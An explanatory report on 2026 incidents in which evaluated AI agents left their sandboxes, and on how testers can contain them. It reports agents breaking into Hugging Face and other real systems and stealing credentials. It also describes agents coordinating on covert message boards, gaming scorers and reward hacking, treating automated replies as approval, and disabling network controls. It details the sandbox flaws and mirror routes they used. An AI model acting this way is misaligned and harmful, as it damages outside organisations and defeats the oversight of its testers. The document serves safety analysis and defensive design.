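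Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all such tests on November 2. The company admits that it should have asked Epoch first and that it lacked additional protections. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the company now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking.

Trajectory never told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone, but it designed the test to push them as hard as possible. The results are good evidence of what agents will try under that pressure, though they give little idea of how often an agent would do the same on a normal task.

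### A German wiki

One further case is hard to classify. Reuters reported on September 4 that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki for programmers as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* puts their edits at 15,000 to 18,000 over three months and reports that they fought the site's moderator to keep their posts up. OpenAI acknowledged the episode and called it a misalignment incident. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet.

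The discovery came from outside the company. Willison quotes researchers who looked for AI agents on the open web after the Hugging Face attack and listed the kinds of site where agents might be able to post. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered. It is unclear whether OpenAI was evaluating or training these agents, so this may not be an evaluation incident.

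### Three ways to reach a real system

In each case, someone left internet access open by mistake or granted it on purpose, or the agents broke through a boundary the tester had set. The table includes the July intrusion for comparison and omits the German wiki.

| Kind | Case | Who ran the test | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open by mistake | Claude, from April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review in July |
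| Open by mistake | Gemini, May | Irregular, for Google | Systems of three companies | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| Open by mistake, as far as is known | Meta's model, disclosed in August | Irregular, for Meta | An outside company; few details | Irregular, which told the developers in late July |
| Granted on purpose | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 25–28 | UK AISI | GitHub, an open-source project and its maintainers | AISI's general security monitoring |
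| Granted on purpose | Reportedly Gemini 4 Argon, October 20 | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI's live website | Epoch at the time; Trajectory from transcripts |
| Granted on purpose, with the site owner's consent | The same agents' later runs, from October 26 | Trajectory Labs, with Epoch | Epoch's live website | Both expected it |
| Boundary broken | OpenAI's models, July 8–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face's production systems, and accounts at other services | Hugging Face |
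| Boundary broken | Reportedly Gemini 4 Argon, October 23 | Trajectory Labs | Epoch's live website, from runs meant to use a copy | Unclear |

Each kind of incident needs a different fix. An unintended open connection is the easiest to prevent, because a tester can check before the first run whether the sandbox can reach an outside address. Anthropic says that such a check could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The check doesn't help when the tester wants the agent online. AISI knew that its agents had internet access but had not limited what they could do there. A broken boundary is the hardest to prevent, because the tester has to find the weakness before the agents do.

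Reaching a real system through a sandbox error is weaker evidence of a model's skill than breaking through a boundary. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws to escape their sandbox and move through Hugging Face's systems. By Anthropic's and Google's own counts, Claude and Gemini entered six organisations' systems, mostly through basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and exposed credentials. These organisations had ordinary security problems that a human intruder could also have exploited.

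Agents that only use access left open to them are not necessarily harmless, though. Trajectory's experiment moved from the second kind to the third in three days. Its agents first used the access they had, and after the company restricted it, some of them tried to get it back. AISI's agents never attacked their sandbox, perhaps out of restraint, or perhaps only because they were already online and had no reason to.

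Some cases also don't fit neatly into one category. Trajectory permitted its agents only to read Epoch's website, so the agents of October 20 had permission to be on the site but not to try to access its private areas. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet but not to deceive the people they met there. In both tests, the network settings allowed far more than the testers intended.

### METR's catalogue, and what the numbers leave out

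METR had begun collecting cases of agents overstepping before any of these incidents became public. The June 2026 version of its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The list isn't limited to agents that reached an outside system, so cheating inside a test can qualify.

METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting people trying to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, although it was the agent in seven of the 44.

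Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 incidents. The later cases support this conclusion. Anthropic, AISI and Trajectory could all reconstruct what their agents had done by reading the transcripts, but Anthropic did not read its own closely enough until July.

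The 44 incidents in METR's catalogue don't show how often agents misbehave. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Nearly half the catalogue therefore consists of Claude incidents that Anthropic chose to describe in detail, while a developer that published nothing could be missing from it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

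METR's definition might also keep two of the year's best-documented cases out of the catalogue, even though outside organisations had to deal with the consequences. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct, which would exclude Trajectory's. It also requires the agent to act deliberately against the user's intention, and Anthropic says most of its agents believed they were doing what the exercise asked.

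Calculating a rate of incidents requires the total number of runs, which few organisations publish. Google and Meta have not published it for the tests at Irregular. Anthropic and AISI have, and their rates look very different. Anthropic reported six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported ten in 122, or about one in twelve.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed ones. It describes the attempts as unsuccessful, so its count might be close to zero by Anthropic's criterion. All of AISI's runs had open internet access and a hard challenge, while Anthropic's total number of runs includes every run where Claude could have got online, whether or not it had any reason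 to try. A fair comparison would need the same model, task, access and definition of an incident.

The dates are also a poor guide to whether the problem is growing. Most of these cases came to light between July and September, but the break-ins at Irregular started in April and May, and people found them only when they had a reason to look.

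## Why do agents go beyond the task they were given?

OpenAI blames the July break-in on three things that coincided: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Its technical report also cites habits the models picked up in training and safeguards missing from the test. Each explanation has some evidence, but most of it comes from records that people read afterward, and few findings separate one cause from another.

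### Impossible tasks

In its own results, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700).

The transcripts that METR read suggest that agents look for another way when they can't solve their task as intended. ExploitGym uses real, published software, so agents often think of downloading a different version of the program or searching for instructions online. In OpenAI's sandbox, both ideas led agents to the package mirror. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, had known for seven hours that it could write to the mirror before using that access to ask for help. By then it had concluded that its assigned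 flaw couldn't be exploited because it didn't affect any later part of the program.

The figure of 47 doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility, because some unsolved tasks may just be very hard. Stuck agents also have more time to find a message board, since they keep running while an agent that solves its task can submit and finish.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain too. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's designers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited as intended. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model solved. Some of the impossible tasks may count as solved because an agent cheated, since OpenAI seems to have accepted any correct flag.

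Most agents with an unsolved task probably never joined the board. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly across the benchmark, more than 4,000 of them had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the main board. An impossible task made an agent much more likely to look for help, but something else must explain why only some did.

### Persistence

OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on. It gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the message board.

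OpenAI set these budgets itself, so if the agents were otherwise alike, the extra reasoning probably helped cause the behaviour, though it is less clear how. An agent that runs for several days has more chances to find the board than one that stops after an hour, even if both are equally willing to use it. To find out whether long work changes what an agent is willing to do, OpenAI would have to compare agents at the moment they found the board.

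METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The split depends partly on how many agents OpenAI ran on each model, so it is weaker evidence that persistence was to blame than it seems. Even a real difference between the models could come from either persistence or collaboration.

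### What training rewarded

Both models learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts, including any cheating.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs for reward hacking and found that it had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward.

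In another case, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time directly. OpenAI's description suggests that this also earned a reward.

The second task had nothing to do with computer security, so agents didn't need a hacking assignment to learn this behaviour. OpenAI says its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. Such probing became more common over the part of one training run that OpenAI examined. The company tries to repair broken training tasks but says it trains at too large a scale to catch them all. Broken tasks in training may therefore have taught the models to probe when they met impossible tasks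 in ExploitGym.

OpenAI found that the message board had a similar history. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which rewarded agents for working together. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

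All this fits what happened in July but doesn't prove that the rewards caused the probing. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe more often because probing has started to work. Separating the two effects would require comparing the model with one trained without those rewards. METR's inquiry did not cover training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own review.

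### Influence of other agents

METR found that over 90% of the agents already on the board joined the attack. Participation was about 20% until one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's machines, then rose quickly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Other agents may have had less influence than the 90% figure suggests. Most of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat, and there is no comparison group of agents that had the same opportunity to attack Hugging Face but never saw the board.

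Better evidence comes from METR's finding that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Reward hacking by itself would have led them to protect their own scores. Some agents recruited others by looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to keep their promises. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

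Direct orders explain only part of the attack, though. METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour and that 21 joined to help their peers. These groups may overlap, so at least 54 agents joined for other reasons. For them, the board probably mattered most as a source of working methods and stolen credentials.

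One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this.

Agents sometimes used the board to hold each other back as well. One agent found email credentials and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

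### Instructions and safeguards

The agents in July were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They didn't have the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that OpenAI's Codex product uses to encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

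After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, developers could prevent much of this behaviour with little effort and still measure hacking ability.

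It is too early to rely on this result. OpenAI ran the test itself and does not say which model it used or how many runs it did. It credits the improvement to ChatGPT's harness in one part of its report and to Codex's in another. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the internal research model after the incident and restricted access to it, so the test may not have included the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is impossible to tell how much the instructions contributed.

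The test also doesn't show what would happen with tens of thousands of agents and a working message board. Even if attacks were much less frequent, one agent might still find something like the 14 Hugging Face tokens, which it could share with all the others.

UK AISI considers vague instructions a possible contributing cause of its incident that same month, according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the test. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but it didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet.

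### UK AISI's simulation

In September 2026, UK AISI published a simulation that measured how often GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models carried out supply-chain attacks without permission. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

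AISI tested Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. The internet targets were simulated, so the attacks affected no live systems. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. If so, it was in much the same position as an agent stuck on an ExploitGym task.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to state more clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Better wording alone may therefore not be enough, although OpenAI's test changed the harness as well as the prompt.

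Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor would presumably have refused, but these runs don't show whether Astra would have obeyed a refusal.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model that suspects a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested. AISI says only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The percentages also count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI found that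 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models, whether or not it completed an attack.

OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI and AISI may both be right about their own tests, and AISI's result shows how much results can differ between settings. In a September 9 addition to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

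### Were the agents after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and Hugging Face believe the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the test would score them.

The best evidence for the first view is that the agents used the board on July 8 to request evaluation material stored on Hugging Face, and that the customer data they later took was mainly test material.

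METR points out that by July 11 the agents no longer needed the flags, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they didn't simply submit these flags, because they had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper and wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using it too. Many were also confident that their own task had no solution to steal. They thought they would have to fool the judge to pass, so they wanted to know how it worked.

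The reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour supports METR's view. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the AI model that read their reasoning had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for its analysis. The categories also overlap, since an agent could learn both a solution and how the scorer had treated it from the record of an earlier attempt. For example, the search for Hugging Face credentials fits either motive, because it began when PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym. Some agents had no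 clear plan and just hoped to find something interesting for the board.

METR's explanation is still the better one for most of the agents that joined on July 11, because it explains why agents that could already produce correct flags kept going. If it is right, removing benchmark solutions from hosting platforms would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

### Misaligned models or faulty tests?

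A model is misaligned if it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. Some people see this year's incidents mainly as failures of the test environment, and they can point to a mistake by the testers in almost every case. Willison wrote that the attacks on real targets in UK AISI's July test were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. Anthropic took a similar view of its own break-ins.

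Careful testers make such mistakes too. Later in the year, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router still gave the agents an easier route to protected systems than AISI had intended. The agents had permission to attack the network, so using the route wasn't misconduct.

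A faulty environment explains how agents could reach a real system, but not why they carried on when they knew they shouldn't. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended. It found no agents in these samples that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. At least one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, so the environment didn't force agents to join.

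Comparisons between models are stronger evidence because the environment stays the same. Five of the seven models in AISI's July test took no unsanctioned action, and the rates in its September simulation ranged from zero to 29.2%. Skill may explain some of the difference, but a fault in the environment can't, since every model faced it.

People who blame the environment can reply that the conditions were extreme. The testers had given the models hacking tasks and removed safeguards that are always in place for ordinary users. The July agents also showed some restraint. One of them found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and METR saw no sign that it did either, although it continued the attack.

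OpenAI combines the two views when it calls the July attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". The evidence that the behaviour was misaligned is stronger than the evidence that the scenario was an outlier. OpenAI's review of its training runs found that the same kinds of behaviour had appeared on ordinary tasks months before the attack, and had grown over time. Trajectory Labs' agents, which reportedly ran on another developer's model with its public protections on, behaved in much the same way.

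## What should an evaluation agent be able to reach, and with whose credentials?

Containment has to work even when a task is broken or a model is willing to overstep. AISI concluded from its July incident that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. A tester has to work out what an agent could reach if it tried everything, which depends on the machine it runs on, the network around it, the services it uses and the credentials it holds.

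Official guidance on these choices is fairly general. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, recommends matching the sandbox to the risk of each evaluation and leaves the decision to senior managers and technical leads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in January 2026. Its Federal Register notice (2026) sets no rules, but it mentions two older security principles that organisations had begun applying to agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires, and zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the replies, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), lists least privilege and narrowly scoped credentials among the most common requests.

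METR's *Isolation Levels* documents Hawk, the organization's software for running evaluations, which offers a "standard" and a "strict" level of isolation.

### Separating the agent from the machine

Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, and code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on that machine. OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw to do this on July 19. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same attack would give an agent control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To get out of the virtual machine, the agent would need another flaw, in the software that keeps virtual machines apart. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start quickly, so it is practical to run each sandbox in its own microVM.

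Another option is gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and handles the agent's requests itself, so an attack written for the real kernel reaches only the imitation. Hawk's strict level normally uses gVisor or microVMs, and it also removes special privileges from the containers. However, evaluations run at the standard level, usually in an ordinary container, unless Hawk's operators change the default.

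AISI's toolkit offers a similar range, from simple containers to full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The model and the software controlling the run stay outside the sandbox and send commands into it, so an agent that takes over its whole sandbox still has no direct access to that software. AISI says future agents might attack the software from inside the sandbox, and that it is considering defences.

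Strong isolation limits what a test can include. METR says none of its hardened sandboxes can use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one to train a machine-learning model has to run in an ordinary container. The virtual-machine sandboxes generally can't run old 32-bit programs, and one of them restricts debuggers, which hackers use to study how a program fails.

Locking down a sandbox can also slow it. In one locked-down setting, which records every program before it starts, a test loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in the open setting. The gap disappeared when 64 loops ran at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on the task. An agent with a two-hour limit could score lower just because its sandbox is slow.

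On July 20, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for every workload in the affected research environment. MicroVMs protect the host machines, but they don't restrict an open network. In July, AISI's agents stayed inside their virtual machines and still reached real people on GitHub.

### Blocking traffic by default

The safest network default is to block every outbound connection except those the test needs. A list of forbidden addresses fails as soon as an agent finds an address that nobody thought to forbid. For example, Trajectory Labs blocked one route to Epoch AI's website, and an agent found another.

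Every Hawk sandbox starts with no internet access. At the strict level, the person launching the evaluation can name individual websites, and the sandbox can reach those exact names through the two standard web ports. Hawk rejects entries that would cover all of a site's subdomains. It allows access to the whole internet only if someone explicitly requests it.

An agent restricted to approved sites may still be able to affect strangers, because anyone can publish software on PyPI or open a discussion on GitHub. A gateway can reduce this risk by limiting the type of request as well as the destination, for example by letting an agent download packages but not publish them.

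An agent that takes over the virtual machine enforcing the sandbox's network rules can change those rules. The tester therefore also needs a separate network control outside the sandbox, on equipment the agent can't administer. An outer control blocked the direct connection that one of OpenAI's agents tried on July 9. OpenAI now describes two separate layers of control for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster.

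### Indirect paths

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but the agents could send requests through the package mirror, which OpenAI had connected to the internet only to fetch software. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the flaws the agents used in the mirror were unknown.

To find indirect paths, a tester has to follow each permitted connection to its end. If a sandbox can reach a mirror and the mirror can reach the internet, the tester should assume that an agent may reach it too. The same applies to cloud services and private links between networks. An indirect path can also lead to the developer's own systems, as OpenAI found on July 19.

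OpenAI first denied all outbound traffic from these sandboxes and deleted the private links between them and its web cache. Its longer-term design prohibits high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored web content to workflows that need it. Other research workloads can use this service to fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. The design still depends on the security of this service, because workloads are allowed to connect to it.

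Outside testers can also overlook the web search and code execution tools that some model providers run on their own servers. A sandbox with no internet access doesn't restrict these tools, because their traffic never passes through it. METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

Hawk can reject requests for these tools. The error doesn't mention the setting that would allow them, because the model under evaluation might read the message.

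### Separate services and fixed limits

A service that many runs share can carry messages between them even if it has no route to the internet. OpenAI had more than one installation of its mirror, and by June 17 agents were exchanging messages on a second one.

The most complete solution is to give each run its own copy of any service it needs and delete the copy afterward. With tens of thousands of runs, this could take a lot of storage and start-up time. A tester could instead install the necessary packages before the run begins, or give every run access to the same fixed snapshot. The snapshot has to be complete from the start, because if a mirror fetches missing packages on request, one agent's download changes what the others can see, even when no agent has permission to write to the mirror.

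After the July break-in, OpenAI removed the mirror from the research environment. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. But separate services won't keep agents apart if the agents can meet on the public web, as AISI's did on GitHub.

An agent also shouldn't be able to change its own limits. At Hawk's strict level, the person launching the evaluation sets the network rules, and a task can't add to them, because tasks often come from a benchmark's designers, who may know little about the tester's infrastructure. Hawk won't start a task that requests network access the evaluation doesn't allow, and it won't run a strict evaluation unless it can apply every control. At the standard level, the task sets its own network access.

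After its agents created public gateways on July 19, OpenAI blocked gateway creation in that environment. Its new controls should also stop compromised services, not just sandboxes, from opening new routes. Trajectory's agents readily disabled a mock network control, which is a good reason to keep the real controls out of agents' reach.

### Credentials for a single run

An agent that installs packages needs permission to download them. OpenAI's login also let agents write files, and many runs shared it. A credential is safer if it belongs to one run, expires soon after the run should end, and allows the agent only to read named resources.

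If each run has its own credential, the tester can cancel one credential without interrupting thousands of other runs. The service's logs also show which run made each request, so an investigation is much easier.

Short-lived credentials limit what one agent can leave behind for another. The access tokens that agents obtained from OpenAI's mirror on July 9 were valid for a year, far longer than an evaluation run lasts. Expiry dates don't stop an agent that has the key for signing credentials, as some of OpenAI's agents did. A tester therefore also has to keep signing keys away from any service that agents can reach, and replace them after a break-in.

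A permission restricts an agent only if the service checks it on every request. Read-only access would have prevented the first message board, because the agents wrote it with the permissions OpenAI had given them, but it would not have prevented the July board. By then OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, but the rebuilt mirror still accepted some writes from callers that hadn't logged in.

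Limiting a credential to named resources restricts what an agent can reach if it steals that credential. At Hugging Face, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent stole temporary credentials from a worker, but they covered only that machine and its current job, so the agent couldn't use them to access the wider cluster's secrets. Other agents got further by finding credentials with broader rights.

Narrow permissions don't protect a service with a serious flaw. A read-only login might still have given the agents administrator access on June 26, if the mirror's flaw in issuing credentials also affected read-only logins. Good credential design mainly limits what an agent can do without finding such a flaw.

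An evaluation also shouldn't run on an employee's own credentials, since the agent would inherit that person's access. Hawk offers restricted credentials for evaluations, and its block on tools run by model providers works only with those, whichever isolation level is used.

The tester can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. The University of Cambridge recommends a microVM sandbox for coding agents in which the host machine holds the login token for Claude, so the agent can't copy the token or post it on a message board. The token still needs narrow rights, because the agent may be able to misuse the connection it authenticates.

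None of these measures would have limited the 14 Hugging Face tokens that the agents found in July. The tokens belonged to strangers, so OpenAI couldn't make the tokens expire sooner or reduce their permissions. A developer can tell agents to use only the credentials it has issued, but the July agents worked hard to get around a similar rule. Blocking the route to Hugging Face would have been more reliable.

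### How small risks add up

A sandbox that almost never fails can still be inadequate for a large evaluation. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in each run, independent of the other runs.

Each run has a 0.9999 chance of staying inside the sandbox, so the chance that all 20,000 runs stay inside is 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.14. That leaves about an 86% chance of at least one escape, and on average two runs would escape. To reduce the chance of any escape to 1%, the tester would need a sandbox that failed about once in two million runs.

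The number of runs is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The 1 in 10,000 failure rate is made up, and no sandbox has a fixed rate that applies to every model. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they hit a limit in their sandbox, while a newer and more persistent one often kept trying. Thousands of safe runs with an older model are therefore weak evidence that the same sandbox will contain a newer one.

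The July agents weren't independent either, since METR found them sharing discoveries on a message board. An escape may take several steps, and an agent that works out only one can post it for others to build on, as happened in May. This sharing makes it more likely that at least one agent escapes. That agent can then tell the rest how to follow, so the two escapes in the example could become hundreds.

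Shared services also break the assumption, because one flaw exposes every run that uses them. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the package mirror has a serious flaw, and that if it does, 1 run in 1,000 will find it and escape. Each run's overall chance of escape is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 runs falls to about 10%, because nine times out of ten there is no flaw to find. If there is a flaw, about 20 runs escape, even if they share nothing with each other.

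The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the tester can do little about it by running fewer agents:

| Hypothetical case | Chance of any escape in 20,000 runs | Chance of any escape in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance | 86% | 18% |
| All runs depend on a mirror that may have a flaw | 10% | 9% |

In the second case, nearly all the risk comes from the mirror. Fixing or removing it would reduce the risk far more than cutting 90% of the runs.

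Layers of protection can share a weakness. If a sandbox and an outer firewall each fail in 1 run in 100, and fail independently, both should fail together in 1 run in 10,000. But suppose both allow traffic to the same mirror, and an agent can take over that mirror in 1 run in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 times higher than the estimate for two independent layers. OpenAI's package mirror was a shared weakness of this kind.

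Administrator access can connect security layers that otherwise look separate. On July 19, agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a single break-in threatened both the systems and the tool used to monitor them. OpenAI now says that preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should each rely on several independent controls. A tester can check that the controls are independent by identifying any accounts, software and services they share.

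### What each design costs in measurement

A tester can choose between four broad levels of access. Each allows different tests and leaves a different risk:

| Design | What it suits | Cost to the measurement | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Tasks whose software and data the tester can supply in advance | Agents fail if something is missing; no test of live browsing | Escape through the host machine or an internal service |
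| Recorded or simulated web content | Research tasks, and tests of how agents treat outsiders | Pages may be missing or out of date; agents may notice the simulation | Escape through the service that supplies the content |
| Approved destinations only | Programming and hacking tasks that need packages | Agents can't get unexpected tools or information | Misuse of an approved site, or a flaw in the gateway |
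| Live internet | Tasks that depend on current websites or a real attacker's full range of tools | Agents may look up answers; results are hard to repeat | Harm to anyone the agent can reach |

For hacking tests like ExploitGym, a short list of approved destinations, like the one Wang and colleagues used, seems to be the best compromise. An offline version could work just as well if the tester installed the right tools beforehand, but it is hard to predict what an agent will need. AISI cites this difficulty as one reason agents are harder to sandbox than ordinary software.

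Simulated content works better for measuring skill than for measuring behaviour. An agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a simulated company whether or not it believes the company is real. It is harder to learn whether the agent would attack a real company, because an agent may notice the simulation, as some of Trajectory's agents did with the copy of Epoch's website.

Live internet access is hardest to justify when the agent only needs to download tools, as in AISI's July test. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. It also says testers will have to justify internet access each time, which used to be the default for this kind of test. Even then, approval to go online shouldn't allow the agent to contact strangers or log in to their accounts.

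### Screening out impossible tasks

Restricting network access can make a task impossible, as it did with OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May. A stricter sandbox would not have fixed that problem. A tester therefore has to recheck each task whenever the network rules change.

The best way to check a task is to run a known solution in the exact sandbox the agents will use, with the same tools and network rules. This catches missing files and blocked downloads that a reviewer might miss when reading the task. METR recommends a small trial run before a large one, and warns that if a tester forgets to approve a website, the agent's connection fails and Hawk gives no error. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, after some of its July prompts led agents to believe they were not.

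This check isn't possible for the ExploitGym tasks that have no known solution. OpenAI could remove the 198 that its models never solved, but any of those that are solvable but very hard could be the most useful for detecting a jump in ability. A reasonable compromise would be to run the 198 separately, in the strictest available sandbox and with smaller budgets at first.

Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But this training might also teach models to call difficult tasks broken and give up too early, which would lower their scores. Testers could measure this by including hard tasks they know are solvable.

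Screening reduces one source of pressure but can't replace containment, since AISI's agents sometimes overstepped on solvable tasks too.

### Testing the repairs

A sandbox that passes a security test may not stay secure. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error or several small changes that seem unrelated to security. It is developing tools that regularly use its own models to attack its research environments and check whether the boundaries still hold. These tests should find weaknesses faster than occasional human reviews, but the attacking models also need secure containment, and a weaker one may miss a flaw that the next model under evaluation will find.

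On September 20, after OpenAI's first repairs, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network restriction and reached an outside service (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not access the live internet (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says that either would have prevented the access.

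## How can dangerous runs be noticed and stopped in time?

Even a well-designed sandbox can fail, so a tester also has to notice when a run turns dangerous and have someone ready to stop it. OpenAI had four warnings about its agents between May and July 2026. Only the last led it to shut down the runs, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

### The warnings OpenAI had

The first warning came around May 26, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in the package mirror and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. These two problems made the July attack possible. In its technical report, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or mention anyone telling the security staff.

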